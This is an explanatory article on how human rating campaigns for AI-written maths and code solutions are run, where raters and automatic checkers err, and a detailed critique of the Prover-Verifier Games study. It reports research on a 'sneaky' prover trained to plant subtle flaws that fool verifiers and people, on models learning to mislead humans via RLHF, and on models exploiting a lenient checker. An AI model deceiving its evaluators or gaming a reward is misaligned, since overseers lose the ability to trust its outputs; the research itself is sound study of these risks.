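# Collecting human judgements of model solutions: how rating campaigns are run, how they go wrong, and what their errors do to the results

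## What raters decide and which numbers come out of it

Human judgements of model solutions are people's verdicts on the written work of AI models, which may be an answer to a mathematics problem with its reasoning, a proof, or a program. Developers and researchers hire crowd workers, contractors or subject experts as raters to judge many solutions, one at a time, and label each, usually as "correct" or "incorrect". A campaign is one organised round of this work, with the same raters, instructions and schedule throughout. Developers and researchers use the labels to train models, to score them, or to measure how easily people can check what the models write.

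A single item can be as small as one solution to a short word problem, which the rater marks correct or incorrect. For example, Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they will split the cost equally. How much does each of them pay? A language model adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, divides by 400 to get 3.25 gallons, rounds up to 4 because paint is sold in whole gallons, multiplies by $50 to get $200, and concludes that each pays $100. Only the division is wrong: 1,150 divided by 400 is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each pays $75. A rater who redoes the arithmetic will mark the solution incorrect, but one who only checks that the steps make sense may well accept it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives this solution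 as an example of a convincing wrong one. The contractors in that study had 45 seconds to judge each solution to problems of this kind.

### Why people still do the checking

The paint problem doesn't strictly require a rater, because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. Developers check a lot of school and competition mathematics this way. They check code with unit tests, which are short trial runs with a known outcome. They check proofs written in a formal language with a proof checker such as Lean, which checks every step mechanically.

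But plenty of work has no such check. A proof written in prose has no final number to compare with a key, which is one reason Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score proofs by hand. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced an automatic grader for olympiad proofs but still relied on human experts for its main results. Software has tests, but they cover only part of what matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project) to review 296 changes that AI models had written. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. They rejected some for style and others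 because the code did not fix the problem or broke something else. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may well have shifted since.

Automatic checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the programs and models that judge responses during training. One of those studies tested four common set-ups of answer-matching software on answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. Another study examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. The causes are often trivial. For example, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points to responses with units, such as "3 hours", where the matching rules cannot interpret the words.

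Unit tests can reject correct programs and accept faulty ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of 731 programming tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers identified 249 tasks as broken, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken. Some tests demanded details that the task description never mentioned, so working programs failed. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

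The proof step in formal mathematics largely escapes these problems. The weak point is the translation of the problem into the formal language. For example, Lean's whole-number arithmetic sets 2 − 3 equal to 0, so a statement that looks faithful to the original problem can mean something else in Lean. Mathematicians call such a statement a misformalization. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic detectors over five Lean benchmarks and their variants and collected 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical demonstration that something was wrong. They concluded that people still have to decide whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem.

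Models now do much of the judging. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Open Proof Corpus* that GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of a test set of proofs, while two human judges agreed with each other on 90.4%. At DeepSeek, automatic labels entirely replaced expert labels in the last two rounds of training. In both projects, however, expert labels had been used to train or test the automatic judge. People may label fewer solutions this way, but errors in their labels can carry over to the judge and affect everything it scores.

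### Three questions about one solution

Suppose the model had made a different mistake in the paint division and written 2.5 gallons. Rounding up gives 3 gallons, which cost $150, so each person pays $75. The final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, and the rater has to decide whether to click "correct".

That depends on which of three things the campaign is asking: whether the final answer is right, whether the reasoning is valid, or whether a person can tell. The grading form of *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, has one field for a correct result and another for incorrect logic, each with the options "True", "False" and "Not Sure". If raters have only one button, the campaign has to choose between these questions in its instructions. Gupta and Joshi note that this choice also determines what counts as an error, since accepting the lucky $75 is a mistake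 if the label should reflect valid reasoning, and rejecting it is a mistake if the label should reflect the final answer.

Requiring valid reasoning as well as a right answer can change how models rank. Dekoninck and colleagues took competition problems with known final answers, kept only the solutions that reached the right one, and had judges read the proofs. The judges were all former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection. Three models had scored about equally well on final answers. Requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% but lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

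Whether a person can tell if a solution is correct depends on both the solution and the reader. Kirchner and colleagues call this property legibility. A right and valid solution may take twenty seconds to confirm, while another that is equally right and valid is harder to check because it goes through three methods before reaching its answer. A wrong solution can be legible too, if its flaw is easy to spot. Researchers usually measure legibility by giving raters a time limit and recording how often they judge correctly and how long they take.

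Whether a rater judged correctly is decided by comparison with a reference label, which may be a match with an answer key, the result of a test suite, or the ruling of experts with no time limit. The reference label can itself be wrong. METR's maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which changes these were. They accepted 68%. If the merge record is the reference, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of good work. But they were reviewing old issues without the projects' usual automatic tools, and on average they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to acceptance. METR attributes the result to noise and subjectivity in the final decision. That seems fair, and it means that neither the merge record nor the second review is a fully reliable reference.

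### What the labels are for

In training, developers usually use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would judge a new solution. In reinforcement learning, a second model then writes many solutions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the second model more likely to write the kinds of solution that score well. At DeepSeek, the experts scored each proof 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). One model learned to reproduce these scores, and its scores became the reward for another model that wrote proofs. Where a reliable answer key or test suite exists, developers can use its result directly as the reward.

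Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether a solution is correct, whether people approve it, and whether the reward model predicts that they would. The developer wants correctness, but training optimises the reward model's prediction, which human weaknesses affect. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) explains that a wrong verdict either penalises the model for a correct answer or rewards it for an incorrect one.

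A model's benchmark result is the share of its solutions that raters accept. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs from six models, and their 13 judges marked 43% of them correct.

Raters' mistakes contaminate the data for a reward model or benchmark, but they are part of what a legibility study measures, because a solution that misleads careful people is hard to check. However, raters also make mistakes because they are tired, hurried or badly briefed, and those mistakes enter the same average even though they have little to do with the solution.

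### Two ways to be wrong

A rater can accept an incorrect solution or reject a correct one. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of incorrect solutions that raters mark correct. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct solutions that raters mark incorrect. (Much of the literature calls them the false positive and false negative rates.) Take 200 solutions, half of them correct, and raters with *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1:

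| | Marked "correct" | Marked "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 90 | 10 (false rejections) | 100 |
| Incorrect solutions | 20 (false acceptances) | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The raters gave the right label to 90 + 80 = 170 solutions, so rater accuracy is 85%. They accepted 110, so a benchmark built on their labels would report 55% for a model whose true score is 50%. The 30 wrong labels change the score by only ten solutions, because the 10 false rejections cancel half of the 20 false acceptances. If *r* had also been 0.2, the reported score would have been exactly 50%, even though rater accuracy would have fallen to 80%. Individual labels matter for training, because 20 of the 110 accepted solutions (18%) are wrong and a reward model would learn from them as examples of good work. Someone who knows *a* and *r* can calculate the true 50% from the reported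 55%, but the 55% alone is not enough to work out either rate.

### Random and systematic error

Two different groups of raters could have produced that table. In the first group, raters make occasional random mistakes, such as a lapse of attention or a wrong click, and every incorrect solution has the same one-in-five chance of being accepted. In the second group, every rater accepts the same 20 of the 100 incorrect solutions and rejects the other 80. Those 20 contain a flaw like the paint division, where the result is a plausible decimal that no one stops to check. Both groups have a false acceptance rate of 0.2.

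*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction between random and systematic errors precisely. An error is random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the solution is truly correct. It is systematic if that chance also depends on other features of the problem and the solution, such as a keyword or how close a wrong answer comes to the right one.

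The difference shows when a developer pays for extra ratings. Suppose three people judge each solution and the majority decides. If their errors are random and independent, an incorrect solution is accepted only when at least two of the three are wrong, so *a* falls from 0.2 to 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The same calculation takes *r* from 0.1 to 0.028, and the reported score falls from 55% to 53.8%. With five raters, *a* falls to about 0.058. In the group with the shared blind spot, the majority accepts the same 20 wrong solutions however many raters are added.

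This works only if the extra ratings go to the same solutions. Rating ten times as many solutions once each would give a steadier figure, but that figure would settle around 55%, even if the rating errors were purely random.

Shared blind spots are also hard to detect within a campaign, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges label about a tenth of their proofs, found 90.4% agreement, and solved 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*² to estimate that each judge errs about 5% of the time. The equation holds if the judges err independently. If both missed the same subtle gap, they were counted as agreeing, so the true error rate could be higher than 5%. It is hard to say how much higher for people, but the overlap can be severe among automatic judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models carried about as much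 information as two independent votes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a blind spot in an automatic grader, which gave too much credit to proofs with a polished framework and technical vocabulary without verifying the conditions that the argument needed.

A model can learn during training to produce whatever its judge wrongly accepts. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added faults to the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the program accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every solution earned the reward by about the fiftieth training step, and progress stalled below the level reached with an accurate checker. A rater without a calculator who passes any total that looks about right makes the same kind of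 error.

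## A worked case: one study's main campaign and its flawed pilot

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, who published the convincing wrong solution to the paint problem, recruited contractors to test whether a training method that makes solutions easier for a small model to check also makes them easier for people to check. They ran a small pilot and then a much larger main campaign, and published results from both. In an appendix, they describe each one and acknowledge what went wrong in the pilot. The models, from the GPT-4 family of 2024, are long out of date, but someone planning a campaign today could make all the same mistakes.

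### Helpful and sneaky provers

The method is a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school word problems. A small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main runs the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. The prover's prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do. In the sneaky role, the prover is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and warned that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

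At the start of each training round, the researchers train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Then they train a new prover against that verifier. A trick that worked in round 1 becomes training material for the verifier in round 2, so the sneaky prover has to find a different one.

The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution is correct. A helpful prover's role is to write correct solutions, and a sneaky prover's is to write incorrect ones. If the verifier scores a solution above the average for its problem, the prover gains the difference when the solution fits the prover's role and loses the difference when it doesn't. If the score is at or below the average, the prover gets a flat penalty of 1. Throughout, "correct" means that a program found the final answer equal to the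 known one.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover on correctness alone, with no verifier. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and late in training became largely unintelligible. Raters judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reported that raters made nearly twice as many errors. With the helpful prover, rater accuracy and speed improved over the rounds, and by the end it solved many more problems than the starting model with equally legible solutions.

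According to OpenAI, the method that produced this legibility achieved only half of the performance gain that came from training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only one. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy that a developer gives up to get solutions that people can check.

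### The main campaign

For the main campaign, the researchers sampled solutions to test-set problems from the helpful prover at the end of each round, the correctness-only prover after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and the starting model. They kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each of these models. Then they assigned the solutions at random to 75 raters, while ensuring that each rater saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from every model.

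The campaign produced 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per rater. With a limit of 45 seconds per solution, that is less than three hours of work. The researchers limited each rater to four hours to prevent learning and fatigue. They paid raters for completing the work and never told them whether a judgement was right. They also excluded four raters whose results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, although excluding raters has its own risks.

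Raters may still have improved or tired within those few hours. But each rater saw solutions from every model, so practice and fatigue should have affected all the models' ratings about equally. The appendix describes how the researchers assigned solutions to raters, but not the order in which raters saw them within a session. That order would matter only if it tended to put some models' solutions before others'.

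Kirchner and colleagues asked raters whether the solution was valid, and raters answered by choosing one of two buttons, "True" or "False". The instructions were to be lenient about language, focus on the mathematics, and make a best guess if time ran out. They also warned that raters might not have time to read everything and that "this is by design". Raters didn't have to solve the problem themselves, and they had no calculator or scratch paper.

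### A month in a fixed order

In the earlier pilot, ten raters had 60 seconds to judge each solution. The solutions came from the sneaky prover and from another training scheme, in which the prover has no assigned role and its reward is just the verifier's score. The paper calls this scheme iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The raters judged the solutions in order of round, starting with round 0, over about a month.

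By the later rounds, the raters had weeks of practice at spotting arithmetic slips, and they may also have been bored. Every rater saw the training rounds in the same order, with later rounds on later dates, so a change in accuracy between rounds could come from the solutions or from the raters. Statisticians call two causes confounded when the data cannot separate their effects.

Suppose solutions from every round are equally hard to check, raters start at 75% accuracy and judge one round per week, and practice adds 3 percentage points a week. Their accuracy will be 75%, 78%, 81% and 84%, and training will seem to have made the solutions steadily easier to check. The table compares this case with other possibilities.

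| What is really happening | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard solutions, practice adds 3 points a week | 75% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Equally hard solutions, fatigue costs 3 points a week | 75% | 72% | 69% | 66% |
| Solutions get 3 points harder each round, raters don't change | 75% | 72% | 69% | 66% |
| Solutions get 3 points harder each round, practice adds 3 points a week | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
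| Equally hard solutions, practice adds 3 points a week, random order | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Rater fatigue and harder solutions produce the same figures. Hiring more raters would not help tell them apart, because raters working in the same order would give the same figures with smaller error bars.

Random order spreads each round's solutions evenly over the four weeks, so every round gets the average of 75%, 78%, 81% and 84%. Practice still raises the overall level from 75% to 79.5%, but it no longer favours any round.

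Studies in other fields have had the same problem. In *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025), a study of simulated artificial vision, every participant saw the images in the same order. The researchers noted that they could not distinguish a change in performance from a run of easier or harder images, and did not interpret their data as evidence of learning or fatigue. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020), a study of crowd annotation, avoided the problem by presenting three items in all six possible orders. Its hypotheses were that mistakes would become rarer along the sequence and slips more common towards the end. If so, learning and fatigue can have opposite effects, and their net effect on a month of work is hard to predict.

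### What the pilot's results could mean

Three plots in the paper come from the pilot. The most important one shows raters judging the sneaky prover's solutions less and less accurately over the rounds. Practice would have raised raters' accuracy in the later rounds, so if it was the main influence, the true decline was steeper than the plot suggests. Fatigue would have lowered their accuracy and could explain the whole decline.

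One of the paper's headline claims depends on this plot. The abstract reports that human accuracy increases over training for the helpful prover's solutions, a result from the main campaign, and decreases for the sneaky prover's, a result from the pilot. Kirchner and colleagues flag the problem in the main text and in the plot's caption, but not in the abstract. The announcement also describes the sneaky solutions as confusing human evaluators, without mentioning the pilot's flaws.

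Some separate evidence suggests that the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. The researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of each sneaky solution. The worst portion remained very poor in every round while the average portion improved, as one would expect if a single mistake sat in otherwise sound work. The printed examples also fit this pattern. An early sneaky solution to a problem about lemonade digresses to the seller's relatives, whereas the paint solution, which has one wrong division, comes from round 3. The solutions may well have become harder for people to judge, but GPT-4's ratings don't measure that, and the pilot doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how large the change was.

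The plot for iterative goodharting shows no significant difference in rater accuracy across three rounds. Practice could have raised accuracy enough to mask solutions getting harder to check, or fatigue could have lowered it enough to mask solutions getting easier to check. With ten raters, the study could also have missed a modest change in either direction. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they lack evidence that this training improves legibility for people, and the data support no stronger conclusion.

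The remaining plot concerns a verifier as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues report that this set-up produced provers with strong performance but poor legibility. Practice would have made the later rounds look more legible than they were, and fatigue would have made them look less legible. It also isn't clear which solutions the raters saw. The caption says they came from the helpful prover, but the appendix mentions only sneaky and goodharting solutions in the pilot, so at least one description is wrong or incomplete. The plot also gives the raters' median accuracy, while the plots for the sneaky prover and the main campaign give the mean. The degenerate sample solution printed beside the plot is probably better evidence of poor legibility than the plot itself.

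The pilot's accuracy levels also can't be compared with those of the main campaign. Pilot raters had a third more time per solution, which could raise their accuracy on any kind of solution. The paper also doesn't report how many of the pilot's solutions were correct. The sneaky prover is meant to produce incorrect solutions, and a rater who notices this can score well by clicking "False" almost every time. Kirchner and colleagues describe accuracy on the sneaky solutions as "comparatively high", but the extra time or the mix of correct and incorrect solutions could be the reason.

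### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The main campaign avoided all of these problems, but it had another that the paper does not discuss. Raters judged the whole solution, while the reference label depended only on the final answer. A careful rater who follows the instructions will click "False" on a solution that reaches the correct answer, $75, through faulty reasoning, and the analysis will count that as an error.

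Even the sample task in the appendix has a solution that raters could disagree about. The problem is to find the total weight of a container of animals, including a pink frog and a green toad that weigh the same. The solution reaches the correct total of 260 pounds, but it contains the statement "the pink frog is a green toad" and at one point gives the unit as "ill". Most raters would presumably treat these as language errors and accept the solution. A stricter rater might reject it, and the analysis would count that rating as wrong.

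Suppose that 15 of 100 solutions with the right answer contain invalid reasoning. A perfect rater rejects those 15 and so scores 85% on this group. The same rater scores 100% on 100 solutions with a wrong answer, since each must contain an error. Over all 200 solutions, the perfect rater has an accuracy of 92.5% and an apparent false rejection rate of 0.15.

If the share of invalid reasoning were the same for every model, it would distort the comparison between models very little. But the correctness-only prover earned full reward for a right answer however it got there, so its share may have been higher. If its share were 15% and the starting model's were 3%, the perfect rater's accuracy would be 92.5% on the prover's solutions and 98.5% on the starting model's. The correctness-only solutions would then look less legible, even though this rater could judge both sets flawlessly.

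Invalid reasoning behind right answers seems to be rare in ordinary solutions to grade-school problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports erroneous steps in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K, the set of problems that Kirchner and colleagues used. The share was much higher on harder problems, at 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Training on final answers can leave a lot of flawed reasoning in place. In *FAPO* (2025), the share of flawed reasoning stayed at around 30% while a mathematics model improved through reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 26.28% of one model's correct responses, although Claude made those judgements. Both papers used harder problems than GSM8K. The steady share in *FAPO* counts against the idea that correctness-only training makes the mismatch between answers and reasoning worse. But Kirchner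 and colleagues described the solutions from late in their correctness-only training as largely unintelligible, and a rater could reasonably call an unintelligible argument invalid even if it ends with the right number.

The mismatch would have to be large to explain the whole result. If raters made errors on 10% of the starting model's solutions and 20% of the correctness-only ones, roughly the doubling that OpenAI reported, the mismatch would have to account for 10 percentage points of error. It affects only right-answer solutions, which make up half of the set, so the share of these with invalid reasoning would have to be 20 points higher for the correctness-only prover, and raters would have to catch every case within 45 seconds. That seems unlikely for grade-school arithmetic. Raters also needed more time to label the correctness-only solutions correctly, which is easier to explain by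 length and repetition than by the choice of reference label. So these solutions probably were harder to check, but the fall in accuracy may overstate how much harder.

Separate results for right-answer and wrong-answer solutions would help to settle this, because the mismatch can only produce false rejections. If raters also accepted more of the correctness-only prover's wrong answers, its solutions were more misleading. The paper combines both groups in one mean. It reports that accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, but this fits either explanation, because hard problems are harder to check and a model is also more likely to reach the right answer to them by luck.

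The helpful prover's improvement is ambiguous in the same way. If its reasoning became more valid over the rounds, raters would have rejected fewer right answers, and their measured accuracy would have risen even if they were no better at telling good solutions from bad. That would be an improvement in the solutions' reasoning rather than in their legibility.

Other studies have kept the two judgements separate. The annotation manual for *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark that tests how well models grade solutions, warned that a solution marked as having a correct answer might still contain bad reasoning, and told annotators to judge it step by step.

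### The problems left out

Kirchner and colleagues needed both correct and incorrect solutions to each problem to compare, so they excluded problems whose 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. This removed around a third of the problems in each round.

The excluded problems are those that are very easy or very hard for the prover. If a prover solves a problem 99% of the time, the chance that 128 independent attempts are all correct is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. At 99.9%, the chance is about 88%. The campaign therefore measured legibility on problems that the prover solves only some of the time. This is sensible, since people have most reason to check a solution when the model is unreliable. But the results give little evidence about problems that a model almost always solves, which may be most of what a user sees from a strong model.

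Leaving out the problems that the correctness-only prover always solved probably also made the average fall in its legibility look larger than it would have been over the full test set, because its legibility fell most on problems it could not reliably solve. Leaving out the problems it never solved would have the opposite effect.

The appendix doesn't make clear whether a problem excluded in one round was excluded in every round. If the researchers filtered each round separately, later rounds contained harder problems, because a better prover solves more of the easy ones every time and occasionally solves some it never solved before. In that case, the helpful prover's solutions became easier to check even though the problems became harder, and its true improvement was larger than reported.

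All of the problems came from a single dataset, which Kirchner and colleagues themselves describe as relatively easy, with quite standardised solutions.

### What followed

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax because they used one piece of writing both to find the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite the solution for readers.

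Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026, using much smaller models. A solver trained only for correctness reached 57.0% on their test set. A translator then rewrote its solutions, keeping the same answer 99.8% of the time, and the combined system scored 56.9%. Their reproduction of the original game reached only 22.3%. Their models and, to some extent, their training procedure differed from those of Kirchner and colleagues, so the 22.3% is not a reliable indication of how much accuracy the original game lost. They also note that their version of the game did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score.

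The tax had almost disappeared, but it isn't clear how legible the system's solutions were. Kim and Lee ran no experiments with people. They read sample outputs and observed that the translator's solutions became shorter and more structured. One of their printed samples shows why that isn't enough. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator notes the 42 books, calculates 3 × 42 = 126, and answers 168, leaving out the addition it had shown before training. A sneaky version of the translator gives the same two steps but answers 126. The reasoning is practically identical, so readers can only tell which solution is right by working out the last step themselves.

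No one appears to have repeated the 2024 human experiment with models trained this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still cites it for the finding that such training makes solutions easier for people to check, a finding that comes from the main campaign rather than the pilot. Much of the later work uses models as readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a partial solution, and *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) has models predict the final answer from reasoning that breaks off early.

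Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, revisited the effect of training for correctness alone, using a language model as the reader. They had it work out the answer from the reasoning, once with the original question and once without, and scored whether the two answers matched. Training lowered this score on 17 of 40 tasks, but the score reliably improved on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points. Training for correctness alone can therefore make reasoning harder to follow, but it doesn't always.

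Some recent studies involve people but ask different questions. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) analysed results from 125 participants who checked GSM8K solutions, some with planted errors, in one of four randomly assigned display formats. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) reported that users found solutions more useful and easier to use when they were split into self-contained steps, but this doesn't show that users judged the solutions more accurately.

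In the study closest in design, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged models' answers to competition-style problems. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's reasoning, in alternating order, so practice and fatigue could not favour either condition by much. The students judged whether the answer was correct, and the reference label was also based on the answer, which avoids the mismatch in the 2024 campaign. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% of the time with it. With 152 judgements in each condition, that is a difference of four judgements, too few to tell whether the reasoning helped or hurt.

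## Defining the judgement and writing the instructions

Any campaign can match its question to its reference label, as Zhu and colleagues did, but someone has to decide what "correct" means before writing the form, because the scale, the time limit and the permitted tools all depend on that decision.

### Answer, steps or whole argument

Raters work fastest when they judge only the final answer. But a program can usually do that where an answer key exists, so asking people to do it is mainly useful in studies of the raters themselves, such as legibility studies.

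At the other extreme, raters can label every step. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for *Hard2Verify*, a test for automatic checkers of olympiad mathematics. They took 80 recent competition problems, collected 200 solutions from three leading models of the time, and had 52 annotators label all 1,860 steps. Most of the annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, though some took up to four hours. The whole job took over 500 hours.

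Unlike a single verdict, step labels show where a solution goes wrong, but they also need a rule for correct work that relies on an earlier error. Teachers often give credit for such work. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark it incorrect, so if the only slip in a ten-step solution is in step 3 and every later step depends on it, eight steps are labelled incorrect instead of one. Their annotators labelled 42% of all steps incorrect, including an unknown number that were marked incorrect only because they relied on an earlier error.

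A missing case is also hard to annotate, because there is no step to mark. *Hard2Verify* instructed annotators to mark the conclusion as incorrect instead. If a solution claimed that "Case 2 follows by a similar argument", annotators had to check that the argument applied to Case 2.

The third option is one verdict on the whole argument, which can give a very different result. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right in *Hard2Verify*, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. An overall verdict is the natural choice if people want to know whether they can rely on a proof. However, raters have to decide how much a small flaw matters unless the instructions specify it.

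### How large a gap is too large

The First Proof project borrowed the system that mathematics journals have long used to deal with small flaws. The project is run by mathematicians who test AI on problems from their colleagues' unpublished research. Its first batch had no formal grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, in which the project ran four AI systems on ten problems and recruited 30 expert referees, who met at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it, and an editorial board combined their reports into one verdict.

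The referees had four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The top two counted as a pass. When some referees asked where the boundaries lay, the editors explained how to grade a solution with a mathematical error or gap. It needed minor revisions if the referee was so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. Otherwise, it needed major revisions.

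This is a good rule because it replaces an adjective with a question about what would happen next. The choice of pass mark also matters a great deal, as a count of the published verdicts on the 39 solutions shows.

| Lowest grade that counts as a pass | Solutions that pass | Problems with at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 (13%) | 3 of 10 |
| Minor revisions (the rule used) | 17 (44%) | 7 of 10 |
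| Major revisions | 20 (51%) | 9 of 10 |

The editors also separated correctness from scholarship. A comprehensible and correct solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands therefore passed, although they closely followed a published paper by the mathematician who had set the problem and did not credit it properly. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a journal would probably have rejected one of them at once if a person had submitted it. A campaign meant to measure whether solutions are publishable would need a rule that lets bad writing or citations fail a correct solution.

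Even with the test, some verdicts were close. One solution attributed a central "fact" to papers that do not contain it. The referees agreed that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten and attributed the range to a "murky threshold" for minor flaws. In the published verdicts, that system passed six problems. It produced nothing for another because of a technical failure, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that it would otherwise have passed, so the threshold may not be the only reason for the range.

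Disagreement about the standard also occurs in olympiad grading. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared human grades for 1,000 proofs with the verdicts of a panel of three AI judges, which passed a proof only if all three judges did. The panel and the human grader disagreed on 121 proofs. Grayzel gave 40 of these to a stronger model, GPT-5.5, without showing it either verdict. Its verdict matched the human's on 22 and the panel's on 18. According to its justifications, the broad argument was typically acceptable and the verdict depended on one technical point, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

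Two graders can agree that a theorem is true and applies to the problem, yet give opposite labels because they disagree about whether the solution may invoke it. A rule in the instructions might resolve this disagreement, though more careful reading won't. The *Hard2Verify* instructions allowed a solution to invoke a known theorem if all of the theorem's assumptions held and the solution stated and applied its conclusion correctly. We can't tell from Grayzel's study how often human raters disagree for this reason, because the adjudicator was a model and the sample was small.

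### Two labels, several grades or a confidence score

Two labels are easy to explain, and the false acceptance and false rejection rates can be calculated directly from them. Grades keep more information. With First Proof's four grades, a reader can move the pass mark afterwards, as in the table above. They couldn't do this if the referees had only chosen "correct" or "incorrect".

However, a scale that leaves out the middle grades can also cause errors. The people who graded Grayzel's proofs used the usual olympiad scale of 0 to 7, while the AI judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 6 was a pass. For a proof worth 4 or 5, the nearest grades available to them were 1 and 6. The panel passed 45 proofs that the human grader had failed, and 32 of those had received a 4 or 5 from the human grader. Much of what looked like excessive leniency may therefore have come from the scale.

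Finer grades also give raters more ways to differ. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers graded the same 171 answers from university calculus quizzes, using one detailed rubric (a list of what earns points). They gave exactly the same score about 45% of the time, and differences of several score levels were common. Raters can therefore still disagree often when they share a detailed rubric. The 45% figure isn't comparable with the much higher agreement between the proof judges of Dekoninck and colleagues, because those judges had only two labels to choose from, while a difference of half a point counted as disagreement in the calculus study.

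Changing the rubric can change a score as much as changing the rater. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a student had to find the local maximum of a function, made mistakes in the derivative and never stated the maximum value. A teaching assistant, whose rubric had only a few score levels, gave 2 points. An AI grader, whose rubric awarded separate points for each part of the task, gave 5. Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible, which seems right. A campaign that changed rubrics halfway through would record such a difference as a change in the solutions.

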